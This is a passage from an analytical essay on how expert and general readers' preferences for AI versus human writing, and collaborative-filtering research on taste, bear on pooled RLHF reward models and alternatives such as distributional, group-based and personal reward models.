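The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited online. Three experts judged each pair of one human and one AI excerpt, as did 19 general readers, or 21 if the AI text came from a fine-tuned model. Readers chose the better-written excerpt or, in a separate task, the one closer in style to the author's original passage. Nobody told them which excerpts came from AI. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and collected 10,920 judgments.

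| Question and AI text | Readers | Odds ratio | AI text chosen | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Quality, prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Style, prompted | Experts | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Style, prompted | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
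| Style, fine-tuned | Experts | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Style, fine-tuned | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The odds ratios can make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one. If readers choose the AI text with probability p, those odds are p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, so the ratio is (p/(1 − p))². An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that experts chose the AI text about 27% of the time, rather than the 12% that ordinary odds of 0.13 would imply.

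The 27% is also an average across three models. Experts chose Claude's prompted text 43% of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% each. General readers chose GPT-4o's text 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%.

### What a pooled vote would hide

The paper doesn't calculate a pooled result, but its figures make one easy to estimate. Give each of the 544 readers one vote on the quality of the prompted text, and let each group divide its votes as it divided its choices. The AI text then receives

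(28 × 0.273 + 516 × 0.574) / 544 = 0.558,

or about 56%, even though the experts preferred the human text by almost three to one.

Experts make up 5% of these readers. If they held a share w of the total weight, the AI text would receive 0.273w + 0.574(1 − w) of the weighted vote, which falls to one half when w is a little over 24%. To reverse the majority for the AI text, a developer would have to count each expert's vote about six times.

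However, a reward model usually learns from individual judgments, so readers who supply more of them have more influence. Each expert judged more pairs than a typical general reader, so experts supplied about 14% of the judgments on prompted text. If every judgment counts equally, the AI text gets 53% of them, and counting each expert judgment about twice produces a tie. Experts' influence on a reward model can therefore depend on how many comparisons they have time to complete, and a developer may not have considered that this affects whose taste the model learns.

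RLHF would enlarge the small majority. If a starting model were equally likely to write in either manner, training with a 56% win rate and β = 0.1 would make it write in the prompted AI manner in about 91% of outputs. Training on the experts' votes alone would reduce that to fewer than one output in 10,000. This calculation treats each kind of writing as a single output, whereas a real reward model scores individual texts, and the experts did prefer some of the AI excerpts.

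Pooling also hides a difference between the AI models. With one vote per reader, GPT-4o's text would beat the human text about 60% of the time and Claude's about 59%. A developer would see almost no reason to choose one model over the other, even though experts chose Claude's text more than twice as often as GPT-4o's.

The study's author-by-author results have the same weakness. Readers preferred the quality of the fine-tuned model's writing for 28 of the 30 authors, but each author's figure combines nine expert judgments with 63 from general readers. If all nine expert judgments went against the AI and 44 of the general readers' judgments favoured it, the AI would still win 61% of the total.

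### Why the conflict disappeared

When judging quality, experts chose the fine-tuned AI text 58% of the time and general readers chose it 70% of the time, so it wins however the two groups are weighted. Better outputs removed the earlier conflict between the groups, so a developer who had given experts more weight to resolve it would no longer have needed to.

The groups still differed in how strongly they preferred the AI text. An earlier analysis, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), used the same experts but only 131 general readers, and found no reliable difference between the groups after fine-tuning. The difference in quality judgments became clear with 516 general readers, so a small panel can make two groups look more alike than they are.

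The reversal among experts is large even if we compare GPT-4o only with itself. Its share of their choices rose from 19% when prompted to 58% when fine-tuned. But each fine-tuned model supplied just one excerpt, which readers compared with three human ones, so the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI texts. The experts' reported uncertainty range, 52% to 64%, accounts for differences between readers but not for chance variation in the texts the models produced.

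Chakrabarty and colleagues think that fine-tuning removed habits that experts disliked. In an interview for the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon mentioned over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness. When GPT-4o was prompted to imitate the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, it compared the weeks after a character comes out as gay to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Two of the three experts specifically criticized the noodle comparison, and all three preferred the human excerpt. All three then preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human excerpt.

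To measure clichés, the team had a newer Claude model list them in each excerpt. Two of the researchers checked the lists separately, and the team kept only the phrases both accepted. Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that fall within these phrases. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

Experts were less likely to choose prompted text with a high Pangram score. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this relationship, and adding two other measured features of style raised the total to only about a quarter. After fine-tuning, the contribution of cliché density was too small to distinguish from zero. Clichés therefore seem to be a modest part of the explanation.

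The Pangram score can't fill the gap. It was close to one for nearly all prompted AI text and close to zero for nearly all human text, so it did little more than indicate whether a human or an AI wrote each excerpt. Researchers could test the role of clichés directly by editing them out of half the AI excerpts and leaving everything else unchanged.

General readers did not penalise text that Pangram could recognise as AI-written. If most annotators are like them, a reward model will learn little of the experts' dislike of such text, and a general bias towards typical text could even make stock phrases score well.

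### Noise or varied taste?

The general readers' agreement on the quality of prompted text was only 0.08, where chance would produce zero. The team interprets such low figures differently in its two papers. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that they expected low agreement because general readers have diverse tastes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call the general readers inconsistent and take the figures as a reason to recruit experts.

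Agreement between readers can't show whether individual readers are unsure or hold firm but opposing preferences. With 57% of choices going to the AI text, two randomly chosen readers agree about 51% of the time and κ is zero in either case.

Repeated judgments by the same person would distinguish stable disagreement from chance. The general readers made about 18 judgments each on average, so a new analysis could check whether the same people kept choosing AI text. *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* reports such data from 21 raters, who each compared 50 AI-written titles with human ones and chose the AI's 61.8% of the time overall. Sixteen raters mostly preferred the AI's titles and five the human ones. If all of them had shared the same 61.8% tendency, usually no more than one or two would have favored the human titles by chance, so some of the disagreement was probably stable.

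Chakrabarty's general readers also don't seem to have answered carelessly. They had to explain each choice, and the team excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. The readers' agreement rose to 0.26 when they judged the style of fine-tuned text against an original passage. Some noise surely remains, but many of these readers could see a difference when it was clear enough.

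The explanations that experts and lay judges gave also suggest that they have different ideas of good writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges tended to praise text that flowed well and was easy to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. One expert admired the distinctive narrator in the fine-tuned model's imitation of Tulathimutte, but a lay judge had to reread the same excerpt and preferred the simpler human version. Another lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for writing long sentences.

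The complaint about Wallace is good evidence of that reader's taste but not of whether the imitation succeeded. It also fits fluency theory. Experts, too, can be drawn to easy prose. Weeks later, when the researchers told 21 of the writers that they had sometimes preferred AI text, one worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and passed over something more unusual.

The experts' higher agreement doesn't prove that they were right, because they were young writers from similar American programmes and may have learned the same preferences there. Experts also don't always agree so well. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists a κ of 0.27 for experts who applied tests of craft to 48 stories, and an average of 0.17 for reviewers of manuscripts. By contrast, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites work from 2004 in which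 raters agreed very closely about the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. Agreement probably depends on how widely the texts vary in quality as well as on who reads them.

The MFA readers' agreement about which excerpt in a pair was higher quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 after fine-tuning, although their choices were then much more evenly divided between AI and human text. This suggests that they were judging individual texts rather than simply spotting and rejecting AI.

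### Two profiles of reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain why some researchers find that readers prefer AI stories while others find the opposite. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and ratings from 101 people. A program measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and changes in emotion. The team then trained a separate model for each reader to predict their preferences from these features, recorded how much each feature helped, and sorted the readers into two groups.

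Most of the lay readers fell into a group whose preferences were best predicted by sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Variety of topics, rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone mattered more for the other group, who were mostly critics and professional writers. The literature students were spread across both groups. The models were fitted without information about who was an expert, so the match with expertise is some evidence that readers' training goes with a different way of reading.

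In the dataset where lay readers often preferred the AI's texts, those texts had longer and more deeply nested sentences on average, but they scored as easier to read because they used fewer long words. A developer who shortened every sentence to please these readers could therefore be making a mistake.

The difference between the groups could also come from which stories people read. Each person rated texts from only one dataset, and a feature that barely varies within that dataset can't help predict their preferences. Readers with identical tastes could therefore end up in different groups. Having the same people rate stories from several datasets would test this.

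The same problem affects the range in how often readers preferred AI text. Business students preferred a small language model's film synopses to those of average writers 57.6% of the time. Literature students preferred AI stories 23% of the time, and critics preferred GPT-4's synopses to those of the novelist Patricio Pron 13.1% of the time. In another dataset, experts preferred stories by early chatbots to stories from *The New Yorker* only 2.2% of the time. The experts compared AI text with much stronger human writing than the business students did, so expertise alone can't explain the fall from 57.6% to 2.2%. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the effect of expertise, since both groups read the same pairs.

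### Poems and one-at-a-time judgments

General readers had already shown a liking for AI poetry in 2024, when Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that people could not tell AI-generated poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably. Marco and colleagues point out that the human poets included Shakespeare and that the judges were average readers. Difficulty may partly explain the ratings, since a poem by Shakespeare is harder for modern readers than a recent imitation. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of which poems these readers enjoyed at the time than of which were better as poetry.

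Judging poems one at a time also hides how similar they are. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a comparison of 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones. The GPT poems repeatedly used rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre and a narrow vocabulary. A reader may like one rhymed quatrain very much but tire of the hundredth, and a reward model trained on separate comparisons has no way to learn about this effect of repetition.

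Adding more readers doesn't solve this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which over 86,000 people chose between passages without knowing which came from AI, and 54% preferred the AI text. That many votes give a very precise average for the people who chose to take the quiz, but they don't show who made up the other 46% or whether those people would prefer human text again.

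### Newer models and other professionals

The models in the main experiment date from 2024, and their successors are better at imitation. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) compared AI imitations with human-edited drafts, using an automatic measure of similarity to a writer's style. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than the human edit in 77% of 324 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 79%, compared with 18.5% for a draft by the older o4-mini. No readers judged these texts, and an imitation can match a writer's measurable habits without being good. Still, the result weakens the assumption that prompted text will always need fine-tuning to satisfy experts.

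Newer AI prose still has recognisable habits, however. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) covers stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. In their explanations, they associated Gemini with clichés, among other things. Expert readers may or may not mind such habits, and only another blind comparison could show whether they still prefer human prose.

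In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a screenwriter, a producer of AI short dramas, a TikTok editor and two of the paper's authors compared human and AI scripts for 45 episodes. Overall, they preferred the human scripts, but by a smaller margin after the AI system had built up a library of writing skills. The screenwriter, however, chose the improved system's script in 9 of 15 pairs. That margin could easily be chance, and the test had only one screenwriter. When the readers preferred a human script, they most often cited its dialogue.

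Some developers already use professional judgment as the standard for a reward model. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) tested its reward model on 500 pairs of stories, measuring how often it chose the same story as screenwriters did. This at least makes clear whose taste the score should predict. But if general readers disagree with screenwriters as they did with the MFA writers, a model could do well on this test and still predict poorly what most of its users enjoy.

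Writers' reactions also can't tell us how designers or musicians would react, since their training concerns other qualities. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias toward AI-generated artworks* reports that participants liked a set of AI images more than a set of human-made ones and could not reliably tell them apart. As with the stories from *The New Yorker*, the result depends on which human work the researchers chose for the comparison. A fair test of professional taste in design or music would give professionals and the public the same pairs to judge, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did for prose.

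## Whose opinions best predict one person's taste

A developer can decide how to weigh MFA writers against general readers by testing how well a score predicts what each user will enjoy, without settling which group is right. For each user, expert or not, the developer hides some of the user's ratings, predicts them from other people's ratings, and counts how often the prediction picks the item the user preferred.

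Averaging everyone's ratings is usually the best way to predict the taste of a user about whom the developer knows little, but it can be worse than guessing for a user with unusual tastes.

### Ways of using other people's ratings

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2018), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, compared several ways of predicting what a person will like. They introduce them with an invented example. Sofia wants to watch either *Batman* or *Fantastic Four*. Five friends have seen both, and all six people have rated three other superhero films from 1 to 5. (The paper misprints the average for *Superman* as 3.6.)

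| Person | Superman | Spiderman | X-Men | Batman | Fantastic Four | Correlation with Sofia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| John | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Linda | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.93 |
| Mary | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Lou | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.00 |
| Friends' average | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | |
| Sofia | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | ? | ? | |

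The last column shows each friend's correlation with Sofia on the first three films. Bob gave them the same ratings as Sofia, so his correlation is 1. Lou liked them in the opposite order, with equal steps between the ratings, so his correlation is −1.

Sofia can combine her friends' opinions in five ways:

| Strategy | Whose ratings count | Batman | Fantastic Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole crowd | All five friends equally | 3.2 | 2.6 |
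| Similar crowd | Everyone with a positive correlation | 3.25 | 2.63 |
| Clique | The two most similar friends, Bob and John | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Similarity-weighted crowd | Everyone, in proportion to their correlation | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Closest match | Bob alone | 2 | 2.5 |

For the similarity-weighted crowd, the prediction for *Batman* is

(0.98 × 5 + 0.93 × 5 + 1 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 − 1 × 3) / (0.98 + 0.93 + 1 + 0.16 − 1) ≈ 4.2.

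Lou's rating has a negative weight, so his approval counts against a film. Using the whole crowd's opinions is the strategy most like a pooled reward, since it gives each film one score for everyone.

Sofia would choose *Fantastic Four* only if she followed her closest match, Bob, and the evidence for trusting him is their ratings of three films. If ratings follow bell curves, two people with unrelated tastes will still have a correlation above 0.9 on three films about 14% of the time. Among 249 people whose tastes are unrelated to hers, Sofia would find about 36 who seem to match her this closely on three films, and about five who do on five films.

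### Predicting which joke a person prefers

To test the strategies on real ratings, Analytis and colleagues used data from Jester, a website where visitors rate jokes on a scale from −10 to 10. They took 14,000 people who had rated all 100 jokes and divided them at random into communities of 250. For each person, they used between 5 and 75 jokes to measure similarity to the rest of the community. They then took 25 other jokes and predicted which joke in every pair the person had rated higher. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times.

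*You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn* (2015) describes an earlier version of the simulation and gives the average accuracy for people who had already rated 90 jokes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Basis of the prediction | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The person's own ratings of similar jokes | 65% |
| Clique of the ten most similar people | 64% |
| Similarity-weighted crowd | 64% |
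| Similar crowd | 63% |
| Whole crowd | 62% |
| Closest match | 59% |
| Length of the joke | 57% |
| One random person | 54% |

The whole crowd's average opinion predicts a person's taste eight percentage points more accurately than a random person's opinion does. Knowing who has similar taste adds only about two more points, even after 90 jokes. This partly supports averaging, because for a typical person the plain average provides most of the accuracy these strategies can gain from other people's opinions.

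The gain from averaging is about what one would expect, given that two people's ratings correlated at only 0.11 on average. The bell-curve formula applied earlier to the Vienna data implies that two people with that correlation put a pair of jokes in the same order 53.5% of the time. One person's ratings correlate with the average of a very large crowd at about √0.11, or 0.33, so the same formula implies that the crowd's average predicts that person's order 61% of the time. Both percentages are within about a percentage point of the simulation's results.

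Adding more people soon stops helping much. When Analytis and colleagues cut the communities from 250 people to 25, the whole crowd's accuracy at predicting one person's taste fell by only about one percentage point.

### When similarity starts to pay

For people who had rated only a few jokes, the best predictions came from the whole crowd and the similar crowd, which leaves out only people who seem to have opposite tastes. The similarity-weighted crowd and the clique began to beat the whole crowd once a person had rated about 15 jokes. The weighted crowd began to beat the similar crowd at about 20 jokes, and the clique at 35.

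After five jokes, the lowest level of experience, the best strategy for more than four-fifths of people was to rely on either the whole crowd or the similar crowd. After 75 jokes, this was true for only 10%.

Relying on people with similar taste helps only once there are many ratings to compare, because similarity is hard to measure. If two people's tastes are unrelated, a correlation estimated from n jokes will typically differ from zero by about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for 5 jokes, 0.27 for 15 and 0.12 for 75. One person's correlations with everyone else had a standard deviation of about 0.13. With five jokes, the noise is almost four times as large as the differences being measured.

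With 15 jokes, the noise is still about twice as large. But the weighted crowd can do well because combining many people partly cancels out mistakes about particular individuals. The best clique size shrank with experience, from about 100 people after five jokes to about 30 after 75. Following only the closest match was almost never anyone's best strategy, however many jokes they had rated.

Missing ratings delay the benefit further. When the researchers randomly deleted half of the ratings, the weighted crowd needed 30 jokes to beat the whole crowd, and the clique needed 50. Access to all 14,000 people helped only slightly, since the weighted crowd still needed 10 to 15 jokes. So even a developer with millions of users still has to learn something about each new user.

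### Mainstream and unusual tastes

Accuracy averaged 62% but varied widely between people. The whole crowd predicted more than 70% of pairs correctly for people with mainstream tastes, but did worse than chance for those whose tastes tended to run against other people's.

The reason is that everyone gets the same prediction. Suppose a person's ratings have an average correlation of m with other people's. With a large crowd, their correlation with the crowd's average rating is roughly m/√0.11. The bell-curve formula then gives the following estimates:

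| Average correlation with other people | Correlation with the crowd's average | Pairs the crowd should predict correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 71% |
| 0.11 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.05 | −0.15 | 45% |

More raters would not help the person in the last row, because they would only make the average a more precise measure of preferences that this person tends not to share.

Similarity can help such a person only if someone else shares their taste. Some people disagreed with most of the crowd but agreed closely with a few others, and cliques and weighted crowds worked remarkably well for them, even after only a few jokes. Others had little in common with anybody, and for one very idiosyncratic person every strategy performed at about chance.

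The tastes of the 300 people in the divided crowd are easier to predict, because a developer can learn about each person from the other 299. Someone whose taste is almost entirely private has no such group, so a developer would have to rely on that person's own ratings or on features of the items.

At the other extreme, some people agreed with nearly everyone to a similar degree. Even after 75 jokes, their best strategy was still to follow the whole crowd or the similar crowd, because they gained little from distinguishing between advisers.

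For this reason, Analytis and colleagues recommend judging recommendation methods by their accuracy for each person instead of their average accuracy. An average gain of two percentage points could mean that everyone gains a little, or that one person in ten gains 20 points and the rest gain nothing. A developer who sees only the average might decide that the improvement isn't worth making, although it matters a great deal to the people whom the pooled score serves worst.

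### Diversity, similarity and two laboratory tests

A crowd can also help people predict their own enjoyment. In *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste*, Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2018) model this benefit as depending on the person's taste discrimination (how sharply they distinguish between options), the crowd's diversity, and how similar the crowd's preferences are to the person's own. A discriminating listener has more to lose from bad advice than one who enjoys most songs about equally and so loses little by following almost anyone.

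Similarity and diversity can pull in opposite directions. Suppose each of n advisers has ratings that correlate at s with a person's ratings and at d with every other adviser's. The correlation between the advisers' average and the person's ratings is then

s√n / √(1 + (n − 1)d).

With ten advisers and s = 0.3, this comes to 0.57 if the advisers differ a good deal (d = 0.2), but only 0.40 if they are more alike (d = 0.5). Diverse advisers have different quirks, which cancel out in the average. Choosing only the advisers most similar to the person raises s, but often raises d too, because people who resemble the same person tend to resemble each other.

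IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, an article from the business school where Müller-Trede worked, describes the two laboratory tests. In the first, 108 people listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the second, participants watched clips from short films and predicted how much they would enjoy the full films, which they watched and rated a week later. In both tests, simple averages of other participants' judgments predicted a person's taste well, and a well-chosen group of 10 to 15 people could be enough.

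The film test is closer to a developer's problem than the joke simulation, because it compared forecasts based on a first impression with later enjoyment of the whole film. But it didn't measure enjoyment after many viewings.

According to IESE Insight, almost any outside opinion can help people judge something unfamiliar, whereas people who know it well do better to ask others with similar tastes. The joke simulation suggests a similar pattern, although experience helped there by making measurements of similarity more accurate, not through familiarity with the jokes being predicted.

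### Which advice people want

People don't always choose the advice that would best predict their enjoyment. *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (Yaniv et al., 2011) reports four studies in which participants used recommendations to choose music. Participants were strongly drawn to advisers whose past choices resembled their own, and demographic similarity also played a part. Highly discriminating people sought a similar adviser's opinion over the majority's, a tendency that was weaker in less discriminating people.

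A discriminating person may be right to distrust the majority, but the joke simulation suggests that a single similar adviser is a poor replacement. Even when two people agree fairly often, one opinion carries limited information. Shen (2016), in *Accidentally Bayesian*, gives the example of Lily, who likes 80% of Chinese restaurants and has a colleague whose verdicts match hers 70% of the time. If the colleague likes a new restaurant, the probability that Lily will like it rises to

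(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90.

If the colleague dislikes it, the same reasoning gives 0.63, so Lily should still expect to enjoy her meal. In experiments, Shen found that people underestimated how closely an adviser's preferences matched their own but gave the advice too much weight. These errors partly cancelled out, so their forecasts were often surprisingly accurate.

One stranger's opinion can still be useful where tastes are widely shared. Shen describes an experiment by Gilbert and co-authors in which people predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Knowing how another person had rated the same date helped them more than a description such as a dating profile, yet most people preferred the description. But for jokes, one random person's rating predicted enjoyment less well than the joke's length did. This may be because people agree more about whom they find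 attractive than about what they find funny.

### Critics as predictors

Critics have no special authority when opinions are judged by how well they predict enjoyment, and film critics predict it badly. A New York University summary of a study of film ratings, *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017), reports that critics' recommendations were unsuitable for predicting what ordinary viewers would like. Some viewers who weren't critics were "superpredictors", whose ratings predicted the average viewer's as well as the best combined ratings did. The researchers advised everyone else to consult sites that combine many people's ratings, or to find a person or critic who shares their tastes.

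This is another reason not to give critics' votes extra weight in a pooled reward meant for the general public. Critics' ratings might still predict enjoyment better than the public's ratings do for critics themselves and for viewers who share their tastes, which would support using expert opinion for those users.

### From jokes to pictures and prose

Results from jokes may underestimate how much similarity between people helps predict taste in art. Only two of the 100 jokes clearly divided people into those who loved them and those who hated them. Higashi likewise found little sign that people's preferences for jokes reversed the average, but did find such reversals between abstract and figurative art. If a few pictures can show which of the two someone prefers, similarity might start to improve predictions after fewer than 15 ratings. Nobody has yet shown this with a dataset of paintings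 as complete as Jester's.

Developers also have much sparser data than the simulation, in which everyone had rated the same 100 jokes, except in the version with deleted ratings. Annotators often judge different outputs. If two annotators each judge 50 pictures chosen at random from 1,000, they will have only two or three in common on average. Choices also contain less information than ratings. Rating 15 jokes reveals a preference in most of the 105 possible pairs, while 15 pairwise choices reveal only 15 preferences. The threshold of 15 jokes is therefore probably too low for ordinary preference data, unless a developer asks everyone to judge some of the same outputs.

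The simulation also included only people who had rated all 100 jokes, fewer than one in five of the Jester users in the dataset. The others may have stopped early because they disliked the kind of jokes on the site. If so, the simulation left out some of the people whose taste the crowd's average would have predicted worst.

Accuracy on pairs doesn't measure how much more a person enjoys one item than the other, either. Ranking two almost equally funny jokes in the wrong order counts as the same mistake as ranking a person's least favourite joke above their favourite. The defence of averaging also applies only to prediction, not to the amplification that RLHF can add afterwards.

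Enjoyment ratings also don't measure artistic merit. Haertel and Carbon's lay raters could consider an object good art without liking it much, so a developer who wants to know about merit has to ask about it separately.

Finally, the simulation treats each person's taste as fixed, although some users are still forming theirs. In Smith and Melara's study, for example, graduate students preferred atypical chord progressions, but undergraduate music students did not. If further training causes this difference, a system that perfectly predicted an undergraduate's current enjoyment would keep supplying typical progressions, and the student would hear less of the music they might have come to prefer.

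## Alternatives to a single pooled reward

Developers can change whom they ask, what they ask, how they combine the answers or how they use the trained generator. Each change helps with some, but not all, of the four problems that pooling can cause: a wrong mixture of annotators, amplification of the majority, discarded disagreement and biases that all annotators share.

### Predicting how ratings spread

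The simplest alternative still uses one model for everyone, but the model predicts what share of people will give each rating, not just the average rating. In the invented example of two pictures that both average 3.5, half of viewers rate the bull terrier 6 and half rate it 1, while everyone rates the farm 3.5. A developer could rank pictures by the share of people who would give them at least a 6, which is 50% for the bull terrier and zero for the farm.

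*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), which concerns inappropriate language rather than art, describes two ways of predicting disagreement. A model can predict the variance of the ratings directly, or it can predict the probability p_k of each rating k and calculate the variance from those probabilities:

variance = Σ p_k (k − average)².

The full set of probabilities is more useful for taste, because the variance alone doesn't show whether people fall into opposing camps. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 7 have an average of 4 and a variance of 4, and so do ratings split equally between 2 and 6.

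A single prediction can look accurate for a crowd and still be wrong about everyone in it. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences*, prove a general version of this. If a model makes the same prediction P for n people whose ratings are s_1 to s_n, then

|P − (s_1 + … + s_n)/n| ≤ (|P − s_1| + … + |P − s_n|)/n.

Errors in opposite directions cancel on the left side but not on the right. For the bull terrier, a prediction of 3.5 matches the average rating exactly but misses every viewer's rating by 2.5 points.

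Chen and colleagues built a model that takes a picture and the traits of its raters, such as age, gender and education, and predicts the distribution of their scores. It can predict scores for one person or a large group. The team trained it on random subsets of each picture's raters, from two people to all of them. This improved predictions for individuals the model had not seen by up to 44%, while predictions for whole groups stayed about as good.

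Predicting the spread reduces how much disagreement is discarded, but only if the developer uses the prediction. HPSv3's developers estimated a spread for each picture but still filtered out many divided panels. Developers also shouldn't reward a wide spread for its own sake, because a picture can divide people when half find it offensive. And a distribution doesn't show whether a particular user will love or hate the bull terrier.

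### Learning groups and protecting the worst-off

A developer can group annotators by their choices. MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors proposed in 2024, starts with a guess about which annotators belong together and fits a reward model to each group. It then moves each annotator to the group whose model best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. Finally, it trains the generator to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off.

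In experiments with language models, the method raised win rates over standard RLHF by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, with no loss for the majority. The researchers constructed these groups themselves, so the result shows what the method can do when clear groups exist.

The method protects the worst-off group, but it doesn't necessarily give each group what it likes most. In the earlier example of simple, medium and complex pictures, it would choose the medium picture, which scores 6 with both groups, because every other choice scores lower with one of them. The sizes of the groups don't affect this choice. A generator that could tell the groups apart would instead give each group the picture it scores 9.

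The rule can also leave the majority much worse off. Suppose 99 people give A a 9 and B a 3, while one person gives A a 2 and B a 3. Maximising the lowest rating means choosing B, so 99 people lose six points each and one person gains one point.

Scores learned from choices also can't be compared directly between groups. Adding ten to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group seems worst off. A developer therefore needs a common baseline before comparing groups, such as how often each group prefers the new outputs to the starting model's.

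The opposing preferences for complexity are the clearest support from aesthetics for learning groups of annotators. But preferences for abstract art had a single peak, and a clustering method may split a continuous range in two, giving people near the boundary a score that fits them poorly. Where groups are real and each has its own reward, what a group's members see doesn't depend on the group's share of the annotators, and one group can't crowd out another. Within a group that divides 70 to 30, RLHF will still amplify the majority's preference.

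Developers can also serve known groups without protecting only the worst-off, as Brodkey and co-authors did in their coffee experiment.

### Personal reward models

A personal reward model gives each user their own scores. For abstract art, the Vienna data suggest that such a model could predict which of two works a person prefers up to 17 percentage points more accurately than a perfect average of everyone's taste.

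Few users will rate enough outputs for a developer to learn their taste from nothing. A common solution is to add a personal correction to a shared score:

r_i(y) = r_shared(y) + d_i(y),

where d_i(y) is how much more or less user i likes output y than the shared score predicts. Everyone's answers help to estimate r_shared, but mostly user i's own answers determine d_i. When there are few of them, the safest estimate of d_i is close to zero, and the personal score becomes the pooled score again.

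Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026), in *PrefMoE*, found that personalised models can still predict the group's favourite even when the prompt states what the user likes. The study used questions about pictures for 50 people with known preferences in entertainment, travel, lifestyle, shopping and fashion. In one example, models kept predicting yoga, the most popular choice, for users who preferred something else.

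To measure this, the team asked models yes-or-no questions about things a user did not like, and counted how often a model wrongly answered yes when the thing was more popular than something the user did like. After ordinary training on the users' data, the rate was 34.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, and 40.2% for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so size alone did not solve the problem.

PrefMoE stores shared preferences separately from each user's deviations and chooses which of them to use for each question. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut the rate to 12.3% and raised accuracy on preference questions from 44.1% to 67.3%. The team added its parts one at a time:

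| Parts in the model | Wrong answers that favoured a popular choice |
|---|---|
| A stored record for each user | 60.3% |
| + learning from the user's profile | 33.3% |
| + more weight on rare preferences | 32.9% |
| + imaginary users with new combinations of preferences | 22.8% |
| + keeping different kinds of preference separate | 14.6% |
| + choosing what to use for each question | 12.3% |

Giving rare preferences more weight hardly changed the rate but raised accuracy by about four percentage points. The measured effect of each part may depend on the order in which the team added them. The test also used stated preferences, such as for kombucha or K-pop concerts, which are easier to record than a taste in painting.

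New users are harder still, because the developer has no answers from them, and personal traits are a weak substitute for those answers. When Chen and colleagues tested their model on people whose traits differed from those of its training group, performance fell by up to 80.6%, with larger drops for artworks than for photographs. Education and experience with art and photography mattered most. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), a paper on arguments over values, describes mixed results from giving models annotators' demographic details.

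A developer can instead ask new users a few well-chosen questions. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer simple patterns and one-third prefer complex ones, as in the experiment with 30 viewers. If people choose the pattern that fits their preference 90% of the time, a user who picks the complex pattern in one pair has a probability of

(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1) = 0.82

of belonging to the smaller group. A second such choice raises this to 0.98.

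*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to many preferences at once. The method first learns which preferences tend to go together. It then asks up to five questions, choosing each for how much the answer should reveal about all the user's other preferences. The resulting responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a model trained to ask questions with reinforcement learning.

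Those users were simulated, and their preferences were about explanations of medical, mathematical and everyday problems. Five questions may be enough if a few broad preferences account for most of a person's taste. Five questions would reveal much less about taste in songs, where even listeners who shared a preference for complexity disagreed widely.

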